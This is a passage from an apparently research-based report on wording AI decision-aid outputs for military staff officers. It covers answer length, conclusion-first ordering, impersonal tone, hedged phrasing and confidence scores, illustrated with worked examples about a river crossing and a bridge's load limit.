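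Friedman, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing length alone in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026). They asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration to judge 15 machine-written answers to reasoning problems. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
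| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot". If so, it would be a better design than simple brevity, because medium-length answers helped people catch errors without making them reject good answers. But the evidence is limited. Each length group contained only two or three wrong answers, on different problems, so one unusually obvious mistake could have produced the peak at medium length. The longest answer was also only 150 words, which is less than a page of a staff estimate.

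### The bottom line up front

Army Regulation 25-50, which governs US Army correspondence, requires writers to put the main point first, a rule soldiers call bottom line up front. Under the regulation, a reader should also be able to understand a document in one rapid reading. The main point comes first because commanders read many papers between other tasks and may stop after the first paragraph, where they can already see what the staff wants. This order can also make checking easier, because a commander who reads on knows what each later paragraph is meant to support.

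Reading a conclusion first can bias how people judge what follows. Psychologists call a related effect anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, even though the number was irrelevant. An officer who first reads that fuel will arrive on time may treat the paragraph about the bridge as support for that claim and look less carefully for problems in it. This is an inference from research on numerical estimates, not a finding about staff papers.

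Where the conclusion appears may also matter less than whether there is one. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, the conclusion came last and contradicted the sound reasoning before it. Some people noticed the contradiction, but people generally followed the conclusion.

Putting the conclusion first raises a separate problem when a model writes the answer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that once a model has given an answer, the text it generates next tends to justify that answer. The analysis that follows a bottom line may therefore be written to support it. Models that reason before starting the visible answer should be less prone to this. A designer can also have the model write the analysis first and then move the conclusion to the top.

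Readers can easily overlook caveats placed low in an answer, as *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) illustrates. The researchers showed 300 English, German and Chinese speakers false statements, each followed by a model's answer to a student who had taken the statement as true. Such answers averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three corrected the student. Afterwards, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 47% of the time when the correction was explicit and 29% when it was indirect. Only explicit corrections reliably changed English and German speakers' beliefs, whereas Chinese speakers responded reliably only to answers that affirmed the statement and then hinted at a problem. The researchers did not test the effect of moving the same correction from the middle to the top, so the results can't show how much of the failure came from its position.

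Caveats can also weaken as AI repeatedly rewrites a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI rewrote scientific texts about a hundred times in succession. Hedged language became more assertive, and readers found the final versions more credible than the originals. An estimate passed from battalion to division goes through far fewer rewrites, but the software may drop a caveat each time a headquarters asks for a shorter version.

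### One summary written three ways

Suppose a decision aid drafts different versions of an intelligence summary about a river crossing, all containing the same information. The enemy battalion there has about 30 armoured vehicles, a drone saw 20 of them leave, and nobody knows where the other ten are. The first version is long and polished.

> **Enemy situation at the northern crossing**
>
> Multiple indicators suggest that the enemy battalion has begun a deliberate withdrawal to the east.
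>
> - **Movement:** A drone observed 20 armoured vehicles leaving on the eastern road at 0540.
> - **Communications:** Radio traffic fell by half after 0600, consistent with a unit on the move.
> - **Pattern:** The battalion has withdrawn under similar pressure before.
>
> **Assessment:** Together, these indicators present a coherent picture of a force giving up its position. While cloud has limited observation of the western woods since 0700 and some ten vehicles remain to be located, the overall trend points to an undefended crossing by nightfall.

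The ten vehicles are easy to miss because they appear in a subordinate clause near the end of a sentence that closes with a reassuring conclusion. The bullets also make the evidence look broader than it is. Only the first reports a movement that anyone saw. Radio traffic can fall because a unit is leaving or because it is preparing an attack, and the third bullet contains no new information about today.

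The second version puts the conclusion first and leaves out the caveats.

> The enemy battalion is withdrawing east and will leave the northern crossing undefended by nightfall. A drone observed 20 armoured vehicles leaving at 0540, and radio traffic has since fallen by half.

This takes a few seconds to read and looks like good Army writing. However, a reader can no longer find the problem by reading more carefully, because 20 sounds like all the vehicles unless the commander remembers that the battalion has 30.

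The third version is plain, with the main doubt in the first line.

> The enemy battalion is probably withdrawing, but nobody has located 10 of its 30 armoured vehicles, which may still be defending the northern crossing. A drone observed the other 20 leaving east at 0540. Cloud has hidden the western woods since 0700. Radio traffic fell by half after 0600, which could mean a withdrawal or preparation for an attack.

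This version still follows the bottom-line rule, because the doubt is part of the bottom line, and it shows the commander what to look for next. But it makes the strength of the case for withdrawal easy to miss, so a cautious commander might leave an open crossing unused. It can also draw attention away from doubts the software has not identified. If the drone operator had counted trucks as armoured vehicles, nothing in the first line would prompt a reader to check the count. Nor would it prompt them to check the fuel estimate. Similarly, a model that relied on an old survey would be unlikely to name the bridge as its main doubt.

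### When plain text is the worse choice

Plain text can be slower to check. A logistics officer can compare a column of consumption rates with the unit's own records in a minute, but would have to find the same figures in a paragraph one by one. Designers should therefore keep formatting that organises data, such as a table of rates, but not formatting that adds emphasis. Bold type on the conclusion, for example, mostly encourages the reader to believe it.

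A short answer should also name its sources. In the conversations that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined, 31.9% of the model's answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% gave a web address. A shorter estimate could omit the appeals to authority without harm, but it should keep the name and date of the bridge survey.

An officer who sees one claim flagged as doubtful may trust the other claims more, assuming that the software has checked them. If so, the plain version would reduce over-trust in the first line but increase it in the rest. The experiments on length don't settle this, because they measured confidence in a single answer, not in the unflagged claims around a flagged one.

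Finally, a short answer may be less accurate. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, found that most models gave more false information when told to be concise. Long answers aren't necessarily safer, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that when models chose their own answer length, the wrong answers tended to be longer than the right ones. A designer who wants short estimates might do better to let the model work at full length and then condense the result, with the full version one click away. The condensing step would need its own test, with caveats planted in the full version, to see whether the short version still mentions details like the missing ten vehicles.

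## Impersonal and terse wording

Even a short, plainly formatted answer can read as though a helpful colleague wrote it. Ball (2026) writes in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that most models use an informal first person. Designers can discourage anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to machines, by making the text impersonal. This may reduce overreliance, but the evidence is thin, and it is stronger for removing warmth or a voice than for removing the word "I".

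### What makes text seem human

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to mark whatever seemed human in 700 answers from language models, then rewrite the answers to seem less human. Two people judged each answer, and at least one of them noticed something human in about 80% of the answers. They saw signs of feelings or opinions in 46% of answers, social skills in 42%, thinking in 40% and a sense of self in 38%.

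The table lists the main features, with a plausible reason each might raise trust. The name "bot#156" comes from *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), which compared it with a human name for a decision-support chatbot.

| Feature | Example | Why it might raise trust |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "we" and "our" | "I checked our routes." | Suggests an author who belongs to the staff and will answer for mistakes |
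| Claims to think or feel | "I'm worried about the second bridge." | Suggests that someone has weighed the question |
| Politeness and praise | "Great question!" | Makes a challenge feel rude |
| Empathy | "I know tonight is hard." | Suggests that the system wants what the officer wants |
| Small talk | "How did the move go?" | Builds familiarity, which is easy to confuse with a record of good work |
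| A name or a face | "Alex" instead of "bot#156" | Gives the user one character to credit with past successes |
| A voice | A spoken answer | Prompts the habits of listening to a person |

All these explanations depend on readers responding to software as they would to a person. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that such social responses "bypass critical evaluation". In a headquarters, the relevant habit is trusting other officers' work. A logistics officer rarely asks an engineer captain to prove a load limit, because the captain, unlike a language model, has seen the bridge and will have to answer for a mistake.

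Wording is only one source of this impression. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied more on an AI presented as an expert or as a companion in their own group. Hegseth's email similarly calls AI a "teammate," and editing the AI's answers won't change that.

### Removing the human features

The simplest way to get impersonal, terse wording is a system instruction, a standing text that the developer gives the model before the user's question. Leaving out a friendly persona may not be enough. *The Decision to Verify* used GPT-4.1 with no instruction about tone as its neutral chatbot, and participants still rated its warmth at 4.8 out of 7. The instruction probably has to name what the model should avoid, such as the first person, praise and offers of further help.

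A second method is to rewrite the finished answer. *Dehumanizing Machines* lists 28 kinds of edit, such as changing "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input." Some edits change the meaning. When a model wrote that it could not be both benevolent and a dictator, one participant replaced "I can't" with "An AI chatbot cannot" and another with "It is impossible to". The second edit turns a statement about the software into a claim about the world. A rewriting program could likewise change "I found no later survey" to "There is no later survey", which is false in the bridge case.

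Participants also deleted words such as "maybe" and "probably" from factual answers, because doubt seemed human to them. Telling a model to sound less human could therefore make it sound more certain. Designers need to keep hedges in some form when they remove the first person.

The third method is training. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, score how human a text sounds by comparing how likely it is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said":

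> score = log [ (P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) ÷ P("It said" + text) ]

P is the probability that GPT-2, an early language model, assigns to the words. A greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero, because people usually say it, and computer code scores below zero. The researchers then trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the lower-scoring one, so that it would favour such answers. The model's answers became measurably less human-like.

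The model seems to have lost little usefulness. On a standard benchmark it improved at reasoning, safety and difficult conversations but got worse at ordinary chat. The impersonal tone probably explains little of the improvement, because a comparison model did about as well after training on preferred answers chosen without regard to their score. In one of the mathematics tests, "I" also appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model could do well by disfavouring answers that contain "I".

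Users didn't clearly prefer the human tone either. In 500 comparisons, people preferred the retrained model's answer 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the impersonal answers clearer and disliked software that claimed to be sorry, while others missed the friendliness.

By contrast, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76% of the 1,100 people in a ten-country survey said they wanted AI to be more human-like than the chatbot they had just used. They had been chatting with it about everyday subjects such as food. An officer who needs a load limit is more like the people choosing between two answers, so those comparisons are probably the better guide.

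### Experiments on pronouns, voice and persona

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested first-person wording and a synthetic voice separately. Their 2,165 American participants asked a mock language model 20 set questions. The answers were identical except for the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answer.

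People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The word "I" had no overall effect, but it raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers. Neither feature changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, and the experiment did not measure whether they accepted wrong answers. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the repeated opening. If so, the result is weak evidence about text written in the first person throughout.

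Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report similar results from a similarly designed study of 1,530 people. The voice again raised perceived accuracy, and the use of "I" again had no general effect. Adults aged 18 to 26, the age of many junior soldiers, rated trust and accuracy lower than older people did. For a command post, the finding about voice matters more than the one about pronouns, because an officer who hears a load limit over a headset can't reread it or see which survey it came from.

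In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied the chatbot's whole persona. The most human-like chatbot had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone, varying delays and a warm manner with follow-up questions. The least human-like had a robot emoji and gave prompt, factual replies. People found the first chatbot more human and wrote more to it, but they entrusted both with about the same amount in a game with real incentives. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small average effect.

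The human-like design did seem to raise reported trust in Brazil, and one version of it seemed to lower trust in Japan, but only about 100 people per country used each version. The conversations were casual and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether a persona leads people to accept wrong answers. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply when the stakes are high.

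Their survey also suggests that rewording has limits. When asked what made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of people mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's grasp of their perspective and 22.5% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth. A model that never writes "I" still replies quickly and to the point, and much of the impression that it is human may therefore remain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that designers also reconsider typing indicators and text that appears word by word.

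Apparent competence may affect trust more than friendliness does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's manner for 115 people, mostly students. Going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Showing that it understood the user's feelings raised trust by 0.5, but claiming to share them made no difference. The instructions for competence also affected what the answers contained, so people had some reason to trust the competent versions more. Even so, an impersonal rewrite would not remove the larger effect of apparent competence. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust ratings, not acceptance of wrong answers.

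*The Decision to Verify* measured how often people accepted a chatbot's answers. In the experiment, 199 people answered six hard multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answer on the page. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and participants could search the web. The warm version rewrote the neutral answers with "Amazing question!", emojis and a friendly closing, but kept the facts the same. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot as with the neutral one.

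However, accuracy on those questions did not change significantly. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted the chatbot's wrong answer because of its warmth would probably have chosen another wrong answer otherwise. Warmth also seemed to raise agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. If both effects are real, removing warmth makes people less likely to accept both right and wrong answers, much like the warning banner in the worked example.

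Warmth also did not clearly affect whether people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person, since 82 participants consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 consulted them for none.

This is the best evidence for impersonal wording, but it supports removing praise and emojis from a chatty aid, not making a neutral one more machine-like. All these experiments used civilians. Staff officers write impersonal prose themselves, so a chatty answer might irritate rather than reassure them. A finished estimate rarely uses "I", so impersonal wording matters most in the chat window, where an officer asks about a route or questions a figure.

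### When machine-like text looks objective

Impersonal text could also increase over-trust. People may assume that a machine is objective and doesn't make mistakes, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. Participants in *Dehumanizing Machines* counted factual and grammatical errors as human-like, which suggests that they expected machines not to make them. A bare "60 tons" might then look like an instrument reading, even though a language model wrote it the same way as the chatty version.

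Some evidence supports this objection. In *HumT DumT*, less human-like text resembled the language of high-status speakers, and other research links high status with perceived competence. But that resemblance was GPT-2's estimate of which speakers the text suited, so it doesn't show what readers believed. In *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), users judged a formal chatbot more competent than a casual one when it requested sensitive medical information, but a second study, about dental flossing, found no such difference. The lower accuracy ratings for career advice that used "I" also fit the objection, because "the system" may have made the advice sound less like an opinion.

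Other results count against the idea that impersonal wording increases trust. The least warm chatbots in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues earned less trust, and the robotic one in the six-country experiment earned no more than the human-like one. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight chatbot personalities and found that an authoritative manner did not affect trust, though a pessimistic one lowered it slightly. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) found that information seemed more credible when it came as a conversation, in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. According to *The Decision to Verify*, they compared conversation with static text such as a Wikipedia article, and the conversational form also made inaccuracies harder to detect.

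The objection therefore seems to hold for some subjects but not in general. None of these experiments tested terse technical figures in a military setting, where the objection is most plausible.

### One answer in two forms

Suppose the logistics officer asks whether full fuel trucks can cross the bridge. The aid's files contain only the old survey. A conversational answer might read:

> Great question! I've had a good look at this, and I think our fuel trucks will be fine on the bridge. The engineers' March survey gives a load limit of 60 tons, and I couldn't find anything newer. I know you're under pressure tonight, so just shout if you'd like me to draft the movement order!

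An impersonal version keeps the same facts and the same doubt:

> Full fuel trucks can probably cross the bridge. The engineers' March survey gives a load limit of 60 tons. The files searched contain no later survey.

| Conversational wording | Impersonal wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | Nothing | The praise goes, and no information goes with it. |
| "I've had a good look at this" | "The files searched" | A claim of personal care becomes a description of the search. |
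| "I think" | "probably" | The doubt stays, without the suggestion of a mind behind it. |
| "our fuel trucks" | "Full fuel trucks" | The software no longer sounds like a member of the staff. |
| "I couldn't find anything newer" | "The files searched contain no later survey" | The limit of the search stays visible. |
| "I know you're under pressure tonight" | Nothing | The claim to understand the officer goes. |
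| "just shout if you'd like me to draft the movement order" | Nothing | A useful offer goes, though a button could replace it. |

Both versions give the same wrong load limit. The impersonal one makes the survey's date and the limits of the search easier to notice, which may prompt the officer to call the engineers. But an officer who mistakes the terse text for a database record may be less likely to call. A note saying that a language model wrote the answer would make that mistake less likely.

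## Hedged phrasing

A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". Officers already read hedges in each other's drafts, so a decision aid can use them without a new display. But hedges help only if they appear more often on wrong claims than on right ones, and if readers interpret them roughly as intended.

Suppose a decision aid makes 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. If it hedges 12 of the wrong claims and 8 of the right ones, a hedged claim is wrong 60% of the time and an unhedged one 10% of the time. An officer who has time to check only 20 claims can then check the hedged ones. If the aid instead hedges 18 wrong claims and 64 right ones, a hedged claim is wrong 22% of the time, barely above the 20% rate for all claims. The second aid hedges more of the errors, but it leaves the officer with 82 claims to check.

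### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compared how decisively 16 models worded their answers with estimates of the models' confidence, using 10 sets of questions. A separate model split each answer into claims and scored how decisively the answer stated each one, from 0 to 1. To estimate confidence in a claim, the study asked the same model the same question 20 more times and took the share of answers that agreed with the claim.

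> faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence

Faithfulness here means that the wording agrees with the model's own uncertainty, not with a source document. If a model states without hedging that a bridge will carry 60 tons (decisiveness 1), but only 12 of 20 repeated answers agree (confidence 0.6), the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness score is 0.6.

Liu and colleagues weighted every level of confidence equally when averaging the scores, so a model that never hedges scores 0.5. Without an instruction to express doubt, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often wrote highly decisive answers even when very uncertain. The best of several simple instructions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. A more elaborate instruction, which described the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges, raised GPT-4o mini's score to 0.75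 on one set of factual questions.

A model that attached the same hedge to every short answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would also score 0.75, because its average gap would be 0.25. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the hedges are in the right places.

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, so a regular user could learn what it means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences containing each such phrase. They did this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across 11 sets of questions.

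The average confidence behind each phrase varied little from phrase to phrase. The spread of these averages within a set of questions (their standard deviation divided by their mean) ranged from 0.08 for two recent Gemini models to 0.29 for a small Llama model, with GPT-5 at 0.16. If a model's phrases averaged 80% confidence, a spread of 0.08 would put a typical phrase only about 6 points from that average. The phrases' meanings also shifted between subjects. When Liu and Cohan used the average confidence behind GPT-5's phrases to predict its confidence in new sentences, the predictions were off by 0.11 within the same set of questions and by 0.26 in a different set.

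Most models were more consistent about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B ranked its phrases in nearly the same order across sets of questions, with a correlation of 0.88, but the correlation fell to 0.27 when the researchers left out sentences without a hedge. An officer can probably learn more from the presence of a hedge than from the choice between "probably" and "possibly". An elaborate instruction like the one in *MetaFaith* narrowed the spread in all four models that Liu and Cohan tried it on, which fits the suspicion that part of its effect is to make models hedge more evenly.

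Even a hedge that tracks the model's uncertainty perfectly can miss an error. A model that has only the old bridge survey will answer 60 tons every time, so it will count as confident and its answer will carry no hedge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) therefore converted each answer's wording into a confidence level and measured how well that level separated right answers from wrong ones. On this measure, called discrimination, 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results below come from a benchmark of short, difficult factual questions.

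| Model | Discrimination without instruction | Discrimination when told to hedge if uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With the instruction, Claude's hedges became useful, while GPT-5's were hardly better than chance. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so some of Claude's gain may come from refusals. But Claude's calibration error, which excludes refusals, also fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while GPT-5's stayed at about 0.47. GPT-5's hedges improved when the researchers let it reason longer before answering.

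Training a model to hedge had mixed results. After training on 8,000 examples, a small Qwen model's discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one benchmark, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on the difficult one, where a simple instruction had achieved 0.66. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may hedge better. Because results differed between models, a defence department still has reason to test each new model with the exact instruction it plans to use.

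### What hedges did to readers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues recruited 404 Americans online and asked them eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer unaided. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight questions right. The first group saw no hedges. For the second, a random half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and for the third, a random half began with an impersonal one ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI. All four groups could search the web.

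| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Correct, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

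First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and confidence and made people more accurate. Impersonal hedges moved all three measures in the same direction, but the changes could be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment is weak evidence that "I" is necessary. First-person hedges didn't make the search engine seem more human, but they did make people less willing to use it.

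First-person hedges raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points in this experiment, although *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that hedging reduced confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. The error about accuracy may come from another comparison in the paper by Kim and colleagues. Within the first-person group, people were correct on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of those with an unhedged one, which is not a significant difference. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate which answers were wrong.

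Hedges placed at random probably helped by sending people to other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The search engine that gave these answers was wrong half the time, and people without it did better than people with it, so almost any reason to look elsewhere was useful.

First-person hedges may also have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When an unhedged answer was wrong, 43.6% of people who saw first-person hedges on other answers still got the question right, compared with 33.0% of those who never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers they were attached to, with 32.8% correct on unhedged wrong answers and 48.0% on hedged ones. If that difference is real, impersonal hedges would suit an aid that places its hedges well, because they would not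 reduce trust in its other claims. The difference comes from an exploratory analysis, so a designer should test it before relying on it.

### How strongly readers take a phrase

Mild hedges may do little to reduce reliance on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "It's most likely" 84% of the time, the same rate as for "I am sure it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. Still, readers may not notice the doubt that a staff officer means to express by writing "most likely".

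Readers also disagree with each other about how much confidence a sentence expresses. Tao and colleagues had five people rate the confidence of each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100. Language models had written the sentences at five intended levels of confidence. Only about a quarter of the ratings fell within one standard deviation of the average that careful raters gave for the intended level. Some of the other ratings came from inattentive raters, but the researchers also consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe".

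The language of the answer also matters. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15 to 18% of the time in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

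People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases expressed weak certainty, than in English, where about 4% did. But the bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, because a hedge conveys less doubt in a language where polite speech is full of them.

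Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to get an "overreliance risk" of 7.5% for GPT-4o in English and 11.7% in Japanese. This is a projection, not a count of errors people accepted, and it assumes that people rely equally on right and wrong answers. The practical concern for a coalition headquarters is that a hedge that works in an English draft may lose its force in Japanese, even when translated correctly.

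### "Likely" in an intelligence estimate

Intelligence services had trouble with hedged phrases long before language models. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65 per cent chance, but colleagues who had approved the same words had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

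US Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), which sets standards for analysis in American intelligence agencies, now gives each term a range.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
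| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. For example, an analyst with one unverified report may judge an attack very likely but have low confidence in that judgment. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them.

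Readers may not interpret probability terms as a published scale defines them. In an online study, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019, *Verbal probabilities*) gave 924 people statements containing the directive's terms. Without guidance, people's interpretations matched the directive's ranges 32% of the time. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66%, while a linked table or a note that appeared on mouse-over made little difference. Intelligence officers who use the scale daily may do better, but the directive governs intelligence products, so a logistics officer may never have studied it.

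Suppose a decision aid writes that the enemy battalion at the northern crossing "will likely withdraw by nightfall". The model uses "likely" because the word is common in such sentences, but when asked 20 times, it predicts a withdrawal only 9 times. An intelligence officer reads "likely" as a 55 to 80% chance. The commander, who doesn't use the officer's probability scale, treats the withdrawal as settled, as most people did with "It's most likely". Both took the word in an ordinary way, but the plan now depends on an outcome that the model predicts less than half the time.

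The word also doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the enemy's plans or the quality of the reporting. A version that follows the directive would separate them:

> The enemy battalion will likely (55–80%) leave the northern crossing by nightfall. Confidence in this judgment is low because nobody has located 10 of the battalion's 30 armoured vehicles.

A designer should add a range, as in "likely (55 to 80%)", only if events that the aid calls likely have happened that often. Otherwise the range makes a habit of phrasing look like a measurement. A bridge's load limit, however, is a fact that somebody can look up, not a future event. "The bridge will probably hold" presents weak evidence about that limit as a forecast, and the date of the bridge survey would be more useful.

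### Hedging everything

The main objection to hedging is that a cautious developer will make the software hedge everything. Users would then either doubt all of its advice and reject some that is good, as happened with the warning banner, or stop noticing the hedges, which would then have no effect.

Poelitz and colleagues measured how often people accepted right and wrong advice. They showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place, without being able to see the board. Participants judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages. In one version, the researchers used the known answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. In another, they added the same hedge wherever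 the model's own uncertainty was high.

The table's last two columns apply the acceptance rates to 100 decisions, first with the experiment's share of correct moves and then with the 80 correct drafts from the earlier worked example.

| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Correct decisions if 36.4% are right | Correct decisions if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% | 43 | 68 |
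| With a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 | 71 |
| Description and hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 | 72 |
| Description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 | 58 |

Compared with the description alone, hedges on known errors cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and of right moves by only 5, a drop that could be due to chance. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty cut acceptance of right moves more than wrong ones, by 18 points and 7 points. Neither drop was statistically significant, with about 42 people per version, but the pattern is what the objection predicts. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which moves were wrong, since 69% of the moves it flagged were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves.

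The last column shows how the value of hedging depends on the software's accuracy. When 80% of the advice is right, even hedges on known errors add almost nothing to the precise description, because small losses on right advice offset large gains on wrong advice. These projections assume that acceptance rates stay the same, and they count a request for an explanation as a rejection. In a headquarters, such a request may take only a telephone call, so hedges on known errors would still be worth having for the bridge.

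Being able to check answers may also explain why random hedges helped in the medical experiment, while poorly placed ones seemed to do harm in the puzzle. The medical participants could search the web, so doubt could lead them to the right answer, whereas the puzzle participants could only say what they would do next. Similarly, in the work by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's confidence helped people judge which answers were right but did not improve their own answers.

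There is less evidence that people learn to ignore hedges. The Japanese results are consistent with this, but those readers formed their habits from the language as a whole, not from one piece of software. The medical experiment had only eight questions, too few to show whether people would still search the web after a month of random hedges.

Hedging should therefore help readers tell correct claims from incorrect ones when the aid hedges a minority of claims, those claims are wrong much more often than the rest, the wording is strong enough to change what the reader does, and the reader can check the claims. A unit can test whether the hedges are well placed by having specialists mark the errors in a sample of old drafts and comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged claims. The other conditions need a trial with officers, because all these experiments used civilians answering trivia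 or medical questions or judging puzzle moves, not staff reading long estimates.

The reason for a hedge also matters. A hedge based on the model's uncertainty would not flag the bridge, but one based on the evidence could. For example, a rule could add a hedge whenever a load limit comes from a survey more than a month old. The sentence could then read, "The March survey gives a limit of 60 tons but may be out of date", and the officer would also know what to ask the engineers.

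## Confidence scores when the model's calibration is imperfect

A confidence score, such as "90%" or "high", is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. It looks more exact than "probably", and software can use it to sort a long list of claims. But answers marked 90% may be right much less often than that, and an officer usually can't tell from the screen.

### Where a score comes from

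A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The simplest confidence score uses those probabilities. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) scored each word by taking the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, the square root of their product.

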